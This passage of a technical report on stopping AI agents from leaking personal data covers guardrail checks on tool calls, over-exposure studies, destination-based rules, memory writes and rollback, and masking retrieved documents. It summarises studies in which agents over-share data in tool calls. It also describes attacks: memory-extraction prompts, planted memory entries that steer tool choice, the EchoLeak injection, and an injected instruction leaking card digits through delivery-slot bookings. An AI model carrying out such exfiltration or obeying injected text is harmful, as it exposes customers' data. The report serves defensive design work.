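The advice and the filter are compatible, because the advice describes a system that the developer has to build. Attaching the filter to the model covers prompts and replies. For everything else, the host has to submit the text itself. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes a function that runs the filter on any text, at any point in an application, without calling a model. To protect the depot email, the host could use it like this:

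1. It holds the email call that the model has proposed.
2. It collects the text of all the arguments, including nested fields, and submits it to the filter. It should keep the field names, since AWS says the filter works better with context.
3. If the filter blocks the text, the host doesn't make the call. If the filter masks part of it, the host sends the masked version.
4. When the tool returns a result, the host filters that too before adding it to the next prompt.

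Step 3 needs an exception for values the tool requires. An email addressed to {EMAIL} will fail, so the host needs either a rule that leaves the recipient field unmasked or the reversible placeholders described earlier.

AWS's security blog gives code for such a check in Strands, a toolkit for building agents. The code runs the filter on user messages, on tool arguments before execution and on tool results. A developer has to add it to each agent and could forget one. The alternative is to scan at a gateway between the agents and their tools. AWS's *Types of interceptors* describes custom code that the AgentCore gateway can run before calling a tool. This covers every agent that uses the gateway, but not calls that an agent makes directly to a tool.

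In June 2026, AWS added InvokeGuardrailChecks, a function intended for agents that the host can call before executing a tool (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the function only detects. It returns a score for each check, and the developer has to choose a threshold and write the code that blocks the call.

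Developers can also put the filter into the gateway's access rules (Jinno, *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, 2026). These rules either allow or deny a request (HKU SPACE AI Hub, *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026), so on their own they can't remove the card number and let the rest of the email through.

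A check on tool calls covers messages between agents only if the coordinator calls the delivery agent as a tool. If the framework delivers messages some other way, the developer needs to add a check where it delivers them, and more checks where the software writes logs and files.

### Sending tools more than they need

Agents often have the data because a tool returned more than the task required. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction file and sends the card number and security code as well. They call this over-exposure and define it with sets of data:

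D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the first tool returned, and D_trans is what the agent sent on. D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is what the receiving tool needs to do its job. The over-exposed data, D_OE, is any data from the first tool that the agent sent on even though the user didn't mean to send it and the receiving tool didn't need it. In the example, D_OE is the card number and the security code.

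AgentRaft searches for such cases automatically. It works out which tools can pass data to one another, writes requests that should lead an agent through each chain of tools, and follows the data to the end of the chain. Three language models then vote on whether the last tool needed each field. Lin and colleagues checked the votes for a sample of 400 requests by hand and found 97.48% precision and 98.25% recall.

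| Unit | Tested | With over-exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of tools | 608 | 347 (57.07%) |
| Requests, about five per chain | 3,035 | 1,158 (38.15%) |
| Data fields sent in those 1,158 requests | 2,756 | 1,803 (65.42%) |

Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public marketplace to find out what people use agents for, but they ran the tests on four agents they built themselves, with 121 functions and GPT-5.1 as the model. The 65.42% figure excludes requests without over-exposure, so the share across all requests would be lower. The researchers also deliberately mixed needed and unneeded fields in the test files. The results show that a model newer than AgentLeak's still over-shares, but they do not show how often this happens in daily use.

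The failures were concentrated in certain chains. Two-thirds of the roughly 1,735 requests in the 347 affected chains led to over-exposure, while none did in the other 261 chains. An operator could therefore test its chains in advance and repair the ones that fail. One repair Lin and colleagues suggest is to split a tool that returns a whole record into tools that each do one thing. If the delivery agent's tool returned only the address, the agent would have no card number to pass on.

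Li and Xu change the arguments of tool calls instead of the tools. They gave 20 everyday tasks to three models, also from 2024, and found unnecessary sensitive data in 81% to 88% of tool calls. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to between 36% and 76%. In their hypothetical example, a user asks about the weather near her oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital. A filter that looks for patterns of personal data might well let the hospital's name through. Their software, ToolMinimize, replaces the name and address with "New York, NY", which is all the service needs.

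To decide how serious a call is, ToolMinimize adds up a cost for each sensitive item in it:

cost = sensitivity × exposure × necessity

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure depends on who runs the tool and ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company without a data agreement. The last factor is 0 if the tool needs the field and 1 if it doesn't. For a card number sent to a courier under contract, the score should be 4 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But the basic version marks a whole field as either needed or not, and an email tool always needs the email body. The card number in the depot email would therefore score 0, and ToolMinimize would leave it in place.

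Li and Xu's remedy is an optional language model that evaluates each item in the text. It adds about 800 ms to a call, while the basic version has a median delay of 1.77 ms. In their tests on 307 tool calls, the basic version reduced the total cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, depending on the model. Of the 20 tasks they ran from start to finish, 16 still worked. The other four were map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed the address.

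### Rules that depend on the destination

The map requests failed because the address was sensitive and necessary at the same time. A rule for "addresses" can't handle this, but a rule for addresses sent to a particular recipient can. The shop might start with these:

| Data | To the customer | To the courier's depot | To the payment company | To an unknown address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | Allow | Allow | Mask | Block |
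| Card number | Show last four digits | Mask | Allow | Block |
| Courier's API key | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Hip operation | Allow | Mask | Mask | Block |

The API key has no exception because, as before, the host can supply it without the model.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* presents FlowSeal, an interceptor that checks where data is going before it checks the content. FlowSeal tracks which protected records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write or share something, FlowSeal extracts the content and the destination. It allows calls to trusted destinations and blocks calls to untrusted ones. For the rest, it checks whether the destination may receive the records the agent has read. If not, a separate language model compares those records with the outgoing text. FlowSeal can then tell the agent to rewrite the text without the protected data, or ask the data's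 owner for consent.

This saves time, because many calls need no content check. But if the shop put the depot on the trusted list, FlowSeal would let the card number through with the address. The shop would need to trust the depot only with particular kinds of data, as in the table.

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested rules of that kind for messages and other channels inside multi-agent systems. Their software, RECONS, detects protected values and changes them only if the recipient isn't allowed to have them. They compared it with blanket masking, which masks every detected value. Residual disclosure was 96.7% without protection, 28.3% with blanket masking and 29.25% with RECONS. The recipient check therefore reduced protection only slightly, while preserving 94.1% of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% under blanket masking. The permissions came with the test scenarios, however, so the results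 don't show what happens when an operator writes the wrong rule.

The detector had missed the value in 95.5% of the disclosures that RECONS failed to stop, so better rules wouldn't help with those. The information-flow labels described earlier might, because they depend on where a value came from. In Fides, a system of this kind from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a health label on the customer's notes would let the host stop an email to the depot however the model worded the operation. The label would also cause the host to stop an email that didn't mention the operation, if the notes were in the prompt. Identifying which messages influenced the answer and running the model again with only those can reduce such false alarms, because the new answer carries fewer labels.

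In the other 4.5% of cases, RECONS couldn't identify the recipient. Unlike an email, a log entry doesn't list a recipient, and the readers of a file can change after the agent has saved it. Even a known destination can be too broad. If the shop allows uploads to a file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account there and have the agent upload to it, so the rule would have to specify the account as well as the service.

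### Small transfers that add up

All of these rules judge one transfer at a time. Over two weeks, the delivery agent might tell the depot in separate messages to allow two minutes at the door, to avoid Tuesday morning because the customer has a hospital appointment, and to expect hired crutches back. The shop could have a good reason to permit each message, but someone at the depot who read all three could guess at an operation. Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage, in which responses that each comply with the policy together disclose something that none discloses alone.

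The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested whether someone could reconstruct a protected value from one channel, a pair of channels or a pair of agents when none of these disclosed it. They found no confirmed case in 179,098 tests. In long runs, most values that leaked did so early and directly. Of 311 first disclosures in replies, messages, logs and files, 188 came in the second or third turn and 69 in turns 11 to 20. However, the turns followed scripts, and requests to confirm a detail caused far more disclosures than any other kind of turn, so the timing may partly reflect where the scripts placed those requests.

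Other researchers have found that combining harmless outputs can reveal sensitive information. Ogundoyin and Ikram themselves cite work by Patil and colleagues, in which an adversary combined harmless answers from several agents and recovered facts that no agent had stated. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) uses tasks in which the sensitive conclusion appears only when an agent combines the results of several tools. Li and Xu cite an average leakage rate of 90% from that benchmark.

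The kind of data may explain much of the disagreement. AgentLeak's scenarios contain many randomly generated values, such as account numbers, which nobody can infer from context. A diagnosis is easier to infer, so Ogundoyin and Ikram's result is reassuring for the shop's card numbers but less so for the hip operation.

Someone can also split a value on purpose. Li and Xu tried ten ways of hiding data from ToolMinimize, and only splitting it across several fields completely evaded detection. The host can counter simple splitting by joining the fields of a call, and recent calls to the same recipient, before it scans them. The same remedy works for a card number split between two chunks of a streamed reply, but for calls the host has to keep text for days instead of fractions of a second.

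Joining the text doesn't help if each piece looks like ordinary data. Suppose the delivery agent can choose among ten delivery slots, and an attacker can view the bookings. An injected instruction could tell the agent to book the slot that corresponds to each digit of a card number, in order. Fifteen bookings would be enough, because the attacker can calculate the last digit using the Luhn check. Every booking would be valid, and none would contain a card number. A limit on the number of calls would work better than a scanner. If the shop allowed three changes per order, each order would reveal at most three digits.

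To catch inferences like the hip operation, the host could keep a record of what it has already told each recipient about each customer, and have a judge read each new message alongside that record. Li and Xu propose a privacy budget for each session, which would limit the total disclosed. Their formula counts necessary data as 0, so the three messages to the depot might add up to 0. It would have to be changed to count permitted data too, and the shop would need to decide what happens when a customer's budget runs out before her parcel arrives.

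A record of past disclosures is a sensitive file, and it covers only what the shop can observe. If the courier and the weather service belong to the same company, that company can combine data the shop recorded as going to two separate recipients. Sending less in each message still helps. In 13 of Li and Xu's scenarios with several calls, the number of sensitive items that appeared in more than one call fell from 17 to 5, so a recipient had fewer details to link the calls.

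## Writes to persistent memory

The note "recovering from hip operation, slow to answer the door" stays in the support agent's memory after the customer's conversation ends. A later session can put it into a prompt for a different task, so saving it carries a risk even though it seems less urgent than an email because nobody outside the shop has received anything yet. AgentLeak showed that agents often store more than they need.

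### How one sentence becomes several records

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory is AWS's memory service for agents. AWS's *How it works* describes a write in these steps:

1. **Storage.** The host saves each message as an event in short-term memory, with a timestamp, a user and a session. Events can also include tool calls. Nobody can edit an event afterwards.
2. **Extraction.** In the background, a language model reads the conversation and writes down facts about the user. Its default instructions ask for sentences that make sense on their own, with specific numbers and dates, and with names in place of pronouns.
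3. **Consolidation.** A model compares each new fact with the existing long-term records. It then adds a record, merges the fact into an old one, or skips it.
4. **Indexing.** The service makes the records searchable by meaning. This kind of search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

Amazon Cloud Developers' *AgentCore Memory’s Philosophy* puts the time for the background work at 20 to 40 seconds.

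If the customer writes "I need a while to reach the door after my hip operation", the shop may store the original message, a fact about Mrs Hill's operation, a line in a summary of the session, a preference for longer waits, and an embedding of each record. Embeddings need protection too, because attackers can invert them to recover text, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out. Extraction can also make the data more revealing, for example by replacing the customer's "I" with her name. The default instructions also allow facts that the model can logically infer, so the memory may contain a diagnosis that nobody stated.

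According to AWS, AgentCore's built-in memory strategies filter personal data out of long-term records by default, but short-term memory keeps the original content. Operators can keep that content for up to 365 days (AWS, *Create an AgentCore Memory*). A card number could therefore be missing from the long-term records but remain in full in short-term memory for up to a year.

The default filter may also leave more personal data in memory than an operator expects. AWS's list of personal-data categories for Guardrails includes names, addresses and account numbers, but not health. One of the sample records in AWS's consolidation instructions is "Name is John", which is personal data by most definitions. AWS recommends checking the stored records periodically to confirm that the filter works.

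Since September 2026, a host can also send content straight to extraction without creating an event (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory*, 2026). This avoids storing the raw copy, but the agent can't reload the conversation from AgentCore. A scan that covers only the function for storing events would also miss content sent this way.

### Where to scan

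| Place of the scan | What it misses | What stays in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Before the raw write | Data the scanner doesn't recognise, and conclusions the extraction model draws later | Nothing the scanner removed |
| At extraction | Data that stays only in the events | The original conversation |
| At read time | Theft of the store, and any program that reads it without the scan | Every copy |

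Only a scan before the raw write can keep a value out of every later copy. The scan has to cover every path into memory, and AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* lists tool outputs, messages between agents and consolidation as well as user input. The drawback is that the agent also loses the value from its record of the conversation. If the host masks the delivery address and the customer returns the next day, the agent has to fetch the address from the order again.

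A scan at extraction can find facts that no single message contained. The customer might mention a surgeon on Monday and crutches on Thursday, and the model might combine them into "Mrs Hill had an operation". However, AgentCore's standard strategy for facts extracts them only from the user's messages. If a tool returned the courier guide, its API key would normally stay in the event for that tool call, so a scan of the extracted facts would miss it.

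AWS recommends scanning before writing the event and again before consolidation. The built-in strategies run extraction and consolidation automatically, so an operator who wants to run their own scan between them would probably need a self-managed strategy, which gives them control of the whole process.

A scan at read time can take the current task into account and apply a new rule to old records. But each read needs another scan, and anyone who copies the store gets everything in it.

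Removing a missed value later takes much more work. Suppose someone finds a card number in memory a month after the write. The shop would have to:

1. delete the event, including the harmless part of the message, because nobody can edit it;
2. find every record the model derived from it;
3. rewrite any record that combines the number with facts worth keeping;
4. recompute the embeddings of the rewritten records and delete the old ones;
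5. search logs, exports and backups for further copies.

A search for the card's digits would find exact copies but miss a summary saying that the customer paid with a card her employer had given her.

### Whether an alert is enough

A memory entry stays in the shop's own store, so a reviewer can delete it before anything reads it, whereas the shop can't take back a card number it has emailed to the depot. The release boundary for memory is therefore the first read, not the write. On this argument, the shop can allow the write and raise an alert, and the agent keeps a useful note if the alert is a false alarm.

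The argument depends on three premises:

- Nothing reads the entry before the reviewer acts.
- Deleting the entry removes the data.
- The shop is allowed to store the data in the meantime.

How safe the wait is depends on how often something reads the entry. If reads come at random, at an average rate of λ, the chance of at least one read within time t is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If a customer contacts the shop once every 30 days on average and the reviewer takes a day, the chance that the agent reads her note before the reviewer does is about 3%. If all the shop's agents share a note and together read it ten times a day, the chance that one of them reads it is about 34% within an hour and almost 100% within a day. Reads also cluster in practice, because a customer often sends her next message within seconds and the host may then reload the whole conversation. An alert is therefore much safer for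 one customer's notes after the conversation ends than for shared memory.

When consolidation merges a memory entry with others, it may drop information about where a fact came from and how the agent may use it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which memories lost restrictions on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. If the source information is also lost, a reviewer who deletes the original entry may have no link to the merged one.

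Whether the third premise holds depends on the rules that apply to the shop. AWS mentions compliance requirements that prohibit storing personal data in any form. If the shop's contract with its payment company forbids storing card security codes, the shop breaches it as soon as a code is stored, even if someone deletes the code quickly. The host has to block or mask such data before the raw write.

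Alerting is reasonable when the shop may lawfully hold the data, few sessions read the store, and the host can find every copy. It is a poor fit for API keys, because a single read by an agent under an attacker's influence is enough to expose the key.

### Rolling memory back

If deleting single entries is unreliable, the shop could restore the whole memory to its state before the write. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) does this for Google's Agent Development Kit by saving a snapshot of a user's entire memory at every write. An operator can roll back by giving a version number or describing the wanted state in words, such as "before the Paris trip".

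ChronoMem chose the right memory version from a description only 20.5% of the time on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. On a second benchmark, the figure is 33.4% in the paper's table and 39.4% in its text. An alert should therefore record the version number when the memory is written, so that the reviewer doesn't have to describe the version.

Restoring a snapshot works better than telling the model to ignore what came later. Su and colleagues asked an agent questions that it should answer as if the later events had never happened. With Llama-3.1-8B on LoCoMo, F1 was 2.3% with only an instruction in the prompt, 28.9% with ordinary retrieval and 36.1% with ChronoMem. These scores measure correct answers, not how often the agent revealed the removed information.

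As a way to remove sensitive data, rollback has several gaps:

- It discards every later note about the customer, including the useful ones.
- ChronoMem updates an external search index only on a "best-effort" basis, so an embedding of the deleted text may survive.
- Every snapshot since the write contains the secret. The rollback procedure deletes those snapshots, but it has no step that erases the separate log of events.
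- It doesn't undo anything outside the memory, such as an email the agent sent after reading the entry.

Besides memory, Shah and Kathrotia list other places to clean inside the agent system: the session history, unfinished memory writes and the model server's cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier text. They cite a test in which the cache from an abandoned conversation branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the deleted text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's cache after the host abandons a branch.

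### Quarantine

To quarantine a suspicious entry, the host puts it in a separate queue that agents can't read, and a person decides whether to release it into memory. AWS recommends blocking clearly harmful inputs, quarantining ambiguous ones, and storing the agent, session, time and source with each quarantined input. With AgentCore, the host has to do this before it creates the event, because memory extraction starts automatically after that.

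Quarantine preserves a harmless note that a block would permanently lose, and it gives the reviewer as much time as necessary, which an alert doesn't. Until the review is finished, the agent works without the information, so a driver might leave before Mrs Hill reaches the door. The host can reduce this risk by storing a masked version immediately, such as "slow to answer the door", and holding back only the original.

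The queue needs people to review it. If the shop's agents wrote 2,000 notes a day and the scanner had the 6.2% false-positive rate of AgentLeak's judge, about 120 harmless notes would enter the queue daily. Reviewing them at one minute each would take two hours. If nobody reviews the queue, quarantined notes are in effect blocked. The queue also holds the shop's most sensitive text, so it needs restricted access and an expiry date. Quarantine doesn't satisfy a rule against storing the data in any form.

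### Drawing stored memories out

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether someone who can only send ordinary queries to an agent can extract what other people asked it. The two agents tested, both running on GPT-4o, were EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, and RAP, which shops on a simulated website. Each agent had 200 earlier queries in memory and retrieved the most similar ones as examples for each new task.

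The attack prompts instructed the agent to return those examples instead of doing the task. They also specified a form of output that suited the agent. RAP, for example, acts on a website rather than writing replies, so the prompt instructed it to enter the old queries in the search box. GPT-4 generated 30 variants of the prompt for each agent.

| | EHRAgent | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Examples retrieved per query | 4 | 3 |
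| Different stored queries retrieved | 55 | 27 |
| Stored queries extracted | 50 (25%) | 26 (13%) |
| Extracted without specifying the form of output | 36 | 6 |

The agents revealed nearly everything they retrieved. Many prompts retrieved the same examples, which limited the attack, but an attacker who knows how the search works can reduce this overlap. When 50 prompts included product words such as "furniture", the RAP agent retrieved 84 different queries instead of 35, although it revealed a smaller share of them.

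Both agents also leaked more when the memory search compared spelling rather than meaning, and when each search returned more examples. A larger memory generally leaked more queries in total but a smaller share of those stored. EHRAgent leaked 31 queries from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500.

RAP's search box is another example of data leaving through a tool argument. The size of the risk is less certain because neither agent kept each user's memories separate. According to the paper, doing so would limit the attack.

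A follow-up, *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), tested agents that did isolate each user's memory. The attack came through a tool that the agent called. Text from the tool stayed in the agent's memory and influenced its later behaviour. The attack extracted 47.0% of the records with 20 triggers and 80.0% with unlimited triggers. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the attacker is in a different position. Isolation still stops one customer from querying another's notes, but it doesn't protect a customer from a malicious tool in her own session.

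### Planted memories and MemLineage

An attacker can also use memory to cause a leak. If the agent stores a malicious instruction or false information from an outside source, it may retrieve that entry weeks later while handling a harmless request and send data to the wrong place. AWS calls this memory poisoning. The entry need not contain personal data, so a scanner that looks only for card numbers and names can miss it.

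*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how strongly planted memory entries influence an agent's choice of tools. Planted preferences for a risky tool affected later, unrelated tasks in 97.2% to 100% of cases on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With harmless memories, the rate was 0%. The tests offered a safe and a risky version of each tool and did not measure data leaks. But if an attacker operates the risky tool, every call sends its arguments to the attacker.

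*MemLineage* (May 2026) tries to prevent this by tracking where each entry came from. The writer of an entry signs it, and the host records which earlier entries were in the prompt at the time. These are the entry's parents. Each parent p has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry c. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new entry inherits the worst level among its strong parents:

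trust(c) = max over parents p of [w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

The bracket is 1 if the weight is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent reads a forged courier notice on a web page (level 3) and saves a summary of it. If the weight is 0.9 and τ is 0.3, the summary also gets level 3, although the agent wrote and signed it. If the summary later leads the agent to propose an email containing the API key, a gate refuses the call because its justification comes from an external source. The agent can still use the summary to answer harmless questions.

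In a scripted test of three attacks, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. The script fixed the agent's behaviour, so the test shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would succeed in use. MemLineage also reduced attacks in small trials with live models. In 5 of 20 trials with GPT-5.3-Codex and no defence, an outside document summarised into memory in one session caused an unwanted email in the next. With MemLineage it caused none, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%. Each write took about 0.2 ms, excluding the extra model call needed if a language model judges the weights.

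The protection depends on the host recording every parent of a new entry. If the host misses one, the new entry counts as trusted by default. Long chains also lead to entries being treated as trusted when the judge's confidence falls at each step. In one scripted example, the weights were 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, so with the threshold τ at 0.3, the fifth entry lost its warning. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

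MemLineage does not try to stop an agent from revealing private memories, but its parent links could help with deletion, since the shop could follow them from a leaked value to every entry derived from it. The log keeps a permanent hash of each deleted entry and a marker with the reason for the deletion, so the shop would have to erase the text separately. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the source messages for as long as any memory derived from them, which conflicts with short retention. AgentCore's events expire after a year at most, so a memory record older than that would lose its source.

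### Remembering an allergy

Suppose Mrs Hill tells the shop's agent that she is allergic to latex and asks it to remember this when she orders household gloves. The shop has a good reason to keep the information, but it is health data. Purpose limitation, which Lahjouji and Colaco describe as central to data-protection regulation, ties its use to a stated purpose. The shop can therefore use it to check her orders, but not to choose advertisements for her or to tell the courier about her allergy.

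Blocking, masking and alerting are all unsuitable when a shop's agent tries to save a customer's latex allergy to memory. If the host blocks the write, the agent may recommend latex gloves to that customer next month. Masking leaves "allergic to {HEALTH}", which the agent can't use to check an order. An alert keeps the allergy but lets any later task read it. The shop needs to store the allergy with a condition on its use.

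Lahjouji and Colaco trace this idea to Hippocratic databases, which attach purpose and consent to data and enforce them at access. AgentCore has some of the necessary parts. Since May 2026, a host can filter long-term records by labels when it retrieves them (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces metadata for long-term memory* (2026)). At first, a model inferred the labels on those records during extraction. Since June, the application can set a label that reaches the long-term record unchanged, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) explains. The shop could use these features as follows:

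1. The agent confirms the purpose with Mrs Hill, and the host labels the entry "order checks only". The label shouldn't mention latex, because AWS warns against putting sensitive content in event metadata, which the customer's own encryption key doesn't cover.
2. The host stores the allergy as a separate record. If consolidation merged it with her delivery preferences, one label would have to cover both.
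3. For each search, the host, not the model, sets the filter according to the task.
4. When the agent contacts the warehouse, it asks for nitrile gloves without giving the reason.
5. If Mrs Hill withdraws her consent, the host deletes the record and the original message.

A label controls who can retrieve the allergy, but it doesn't ensure that the agent retrieves it when it matters. A search for "gloves" might return her last three orders and leave out the allergy. A personal-data filter might delete it, or a rollback might restore a version from before she mentioned it. Unlike most wrong deletions, which are only inconvenient, this one could make someone ill. The shop would do better to keep the allergy in a field of her customer account, which ordinary code checks on every order, and to store nothing about it in the agent's memory.

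## Retrieved content before the model reads it

A customer asks the support agent why the tracking page shows no updates for her parcel. The host searches the internal documents, and the best match is the courier guide with the API key in it. The host can scan the guide at this point, because the model doesn't receive the text until the host adds it to the prompt. Order records, customers' emails and the agent's own stored notes reach the model the same way.

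### Two reasons to scan

The host may want to keep sensitive data out of the prompt, or to catch text that would lead the agent to send data out. A scanner built for one of these purposes will usually miss content relevant to the other. The courier guide contains a key but no suspicious instruction, while a stranger's email instructing the agent to forward the guide may contain no sensitive data.

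| | Sensitive data | Text that would steer the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The API key in the courier guide | A stranger's email asking the agent to send him the guide |
| Usual source | The shop's own records | Outsiders, through emails, web pages or tool results |
| Detection | Patterns, fingerprints, labels, entity recognisers | A model trained on injections, or a rule about the source |
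| Suitable response | Mask the value | Withhold the whole text, or restrict what the agent can do after reading it |

Masking works for the guide because the rest of it still explains the tracking page, but it works badly for the stranger's email. If the host removes the sentence that looks like a command, the attacker's other sentences remain, possibly including the forged notice about the courier's key.

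Microsoft 365 Copilot has separate controls for the two purposes. One policy excludes emails and files with certain sensitivity labels. Another, which Microsoft describes as a way to reduce the risk of prompt injection, excludes all emails from outside the organisation. This second policy filters only by source, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. The shop couldn't use such a rule, because its agent has to answer customers, who are outsiders. The shop could instead stop the agent from emailing new addresses in any session where the agent has read a customer's email.

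EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, meant that an outsider's email, once Copilot retrieved it, could cause data to leak from Copilot's context without the user clicking anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. Scanning such an email for card numbers would probably find nothing, but scanning the user's other documents could at least reduce what the attacker gets.

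If a language model does the masking, the shop should check customers' emails for injections before that model reads them. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a system in which one model removes sensitive details from retrieved text before another model answers the question. The paper assumes that the retrieved text contains no injections, and acknowledges that a malicious passage could otherwise disable the masking. Patterns and fingerprints don't have this weakness, because they don't follow instructions.

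### Where to mask

The host can mask retrieved content at three points:

- **Before indexing.** The host masks each document once, then divides it into passages, computes their embeddings and stores them.
- **At query time.** The index contains the original text, and the host masks the passages that a search returns.
- **At prompt assembly.** The host masks the complete prompt, including the customer's request, earlier messages and tool results.

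| | Before indexing | At query time | At prompt assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a wrong mask | Index the original again | Change the rule for later searches | Change the rule for later prompts |
| Different rules for different users | Only with separate indexes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on the search | Masked values no longer help to find a passage | None | None |
| Delay for each request | None | A scan of the retrieved passages | A scan of the whole prompt |
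| What stays unmasked | Text that doesn't come from the index | The index, the request and other tool results | The index |

Only masking before indexing protects the index itself. If an outside company computes the embeddings, it receives every document, including those no search ever returns. Deleting a document later may not remove its data, because some vector databases only mark the embedding as deleted and leave it in storage. *Ghost Vectors* (2026), a study of such databases, reconstructed text from these leftover embeddings. In a clinical test, it recovered 65.0% of patient names and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers. It recovered nothing once the embeddings were actually removed from storage. These rates come from artificial records and a reconstruction model adapted to clinical text. On 100 real hospital records, an unadapted model reconstructed almost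 nothing, so the risk depends heavily on how well the attacker's model fits the data.

The drawback of masking early is that mistakes last. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a technical support assistant at a Romanian government agency. Its index has 24,914 passages, most of them from 15,073 resolved support tickets, which the agency masks before indexing. The software automatically built a list of technicians' usernames to mask, but the list also included two common Romanian words. For eleven days, it masked those words throughout the index, damaging about 3,000 passages, until one of those passages turned up in a search. The agency then had to correct the list and index the tickets again. It now treats any supposed username that appears in more than 1,000 tickets as an ordinary word.

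When rules are applied at query time, a corrected rule applies to the next search, although products can be slower. Microsoft says that changes to a Copilot policy can take up to four hours to take effect. Al Masoud and colleagues give another reason to mask after the search, which is that masking with a language model is expensive. If the shop masked thousands of passages in advance and then changed its policy, it would waste that money.

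Late masking is also the only practical option if users have different rights. A clerk who handles refunds may need the last four digits of a card, while the customer's driver doesn't. With a masked index, the shop would have to keep one copy for clerks and another for drivers. Reversible placeholders could restore the digits for the clerk, but the table that maps them to the original values would have to last as long as the index and contain every value masked in it. Masking at query time only needs a table for the current session.

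However, an unmasked index can reveal who a masked passage is about. Al Masoud and colleagues imagine a police database whose policy hides the names of people who committed minor offences. Someone asks what John Doe did, and the system answers that a man didn't pay for his parking space. If the person asking knows that the database contains only one John Doe, the answer identifies him. The search found the passage because his name was still in the index. If the police had masked names before indexing, a search for "John Doe" would have had no name to match.

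The same loss can make a legitimate search fail. If every delivery note starts with {NAME}, a search for Mrs Hill's notes can't distinguish hers from anyone else's. The shop could store a customer number beside each note, outside the text it embeds, and have the host search only the notes with her number. That works when the host knows which customer the request concerns, but not when a clerk asks for "the customer whose neighbour took the parcel, Hill or Hall".

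### Measured effects on search and answers

Recent studies provide more evidence about how masking affects answers than about how it affects search. Mușetoiu's assistant passed 20 of 27 automatic checks before a second round of masking, which made 64,701 replacements in 81% of the tickets, and 23 afterwards. The new passes came from questions that asked for a draft database command. The model had copied an earlier applicant's identifiers from the old tickets into its draft, but once placeholders replaced the real values, it wrote a template for the technician to fill in.

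A difference of three checks is small, and Mușetoiu says the model's answers vary between runs. A configuration error also cut off the start of long prompts during both tests. The explanation is still plausible for the shop. If past emails in the index contain {ORDER_NUMBER}, the agent can't copy someone else's order number into a reply.

To train the search, Mușetoiu paired users' original questions with masked tickets. The trained search put the right ticket among its first ten results for 85.0% of 300 test questions. Search over masked text can therefore work well, but he gives no figure for unmasked text to compare. His users mostly describe technical problems, so a name in the ticket would rarely help them find it. Masking could harm search more in a shop where people search by customer.

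Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared masking the documents before indexing with masking only the finished answer. They used 800 news articles, emails and court cases. For each document, GPT-4o mini wrote a summary, which they compared with a summary of the original text. In a separate task, the model listed the private information in the document, and a language model scored how much of it leaked, from 0 for none to 100. For the 300 emails, from the collapsed energy company Enron, the results were:

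| Form of masking | What they masked | Word overlap with original summary | Similarity in meaning | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Documents | 0.33 | 0.79 | 31 |
| Deletion | Answer | 0.95 | 0.84 | 38 |
| Type labels | Documents | 0.33 | 0.79 | 48 |
| Type labels | Answer | 0.92 | 0.82 | 43 |
| Realistic substitutes | Documents | 0.26 | 0.74 | 30 |
| Realistic substitutes | Answer | 0.62 | 0.70 | 18 |

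Bodea and colleagues conclude that masking the documents protects better than masking the answer but lowers quality more. Word overlap overstates that loss of quality. When they masked the answer, they changed a few words in the original summary, so most of it was bound to match. When they masked the documents, the model wrote a new summary, which would differ in wording even if it were equally good. Measured by similarity in meaning, deletion and type labels scored only slightly worse when applied to the documents than to the answer, and realistic substitutes scored slightly better.

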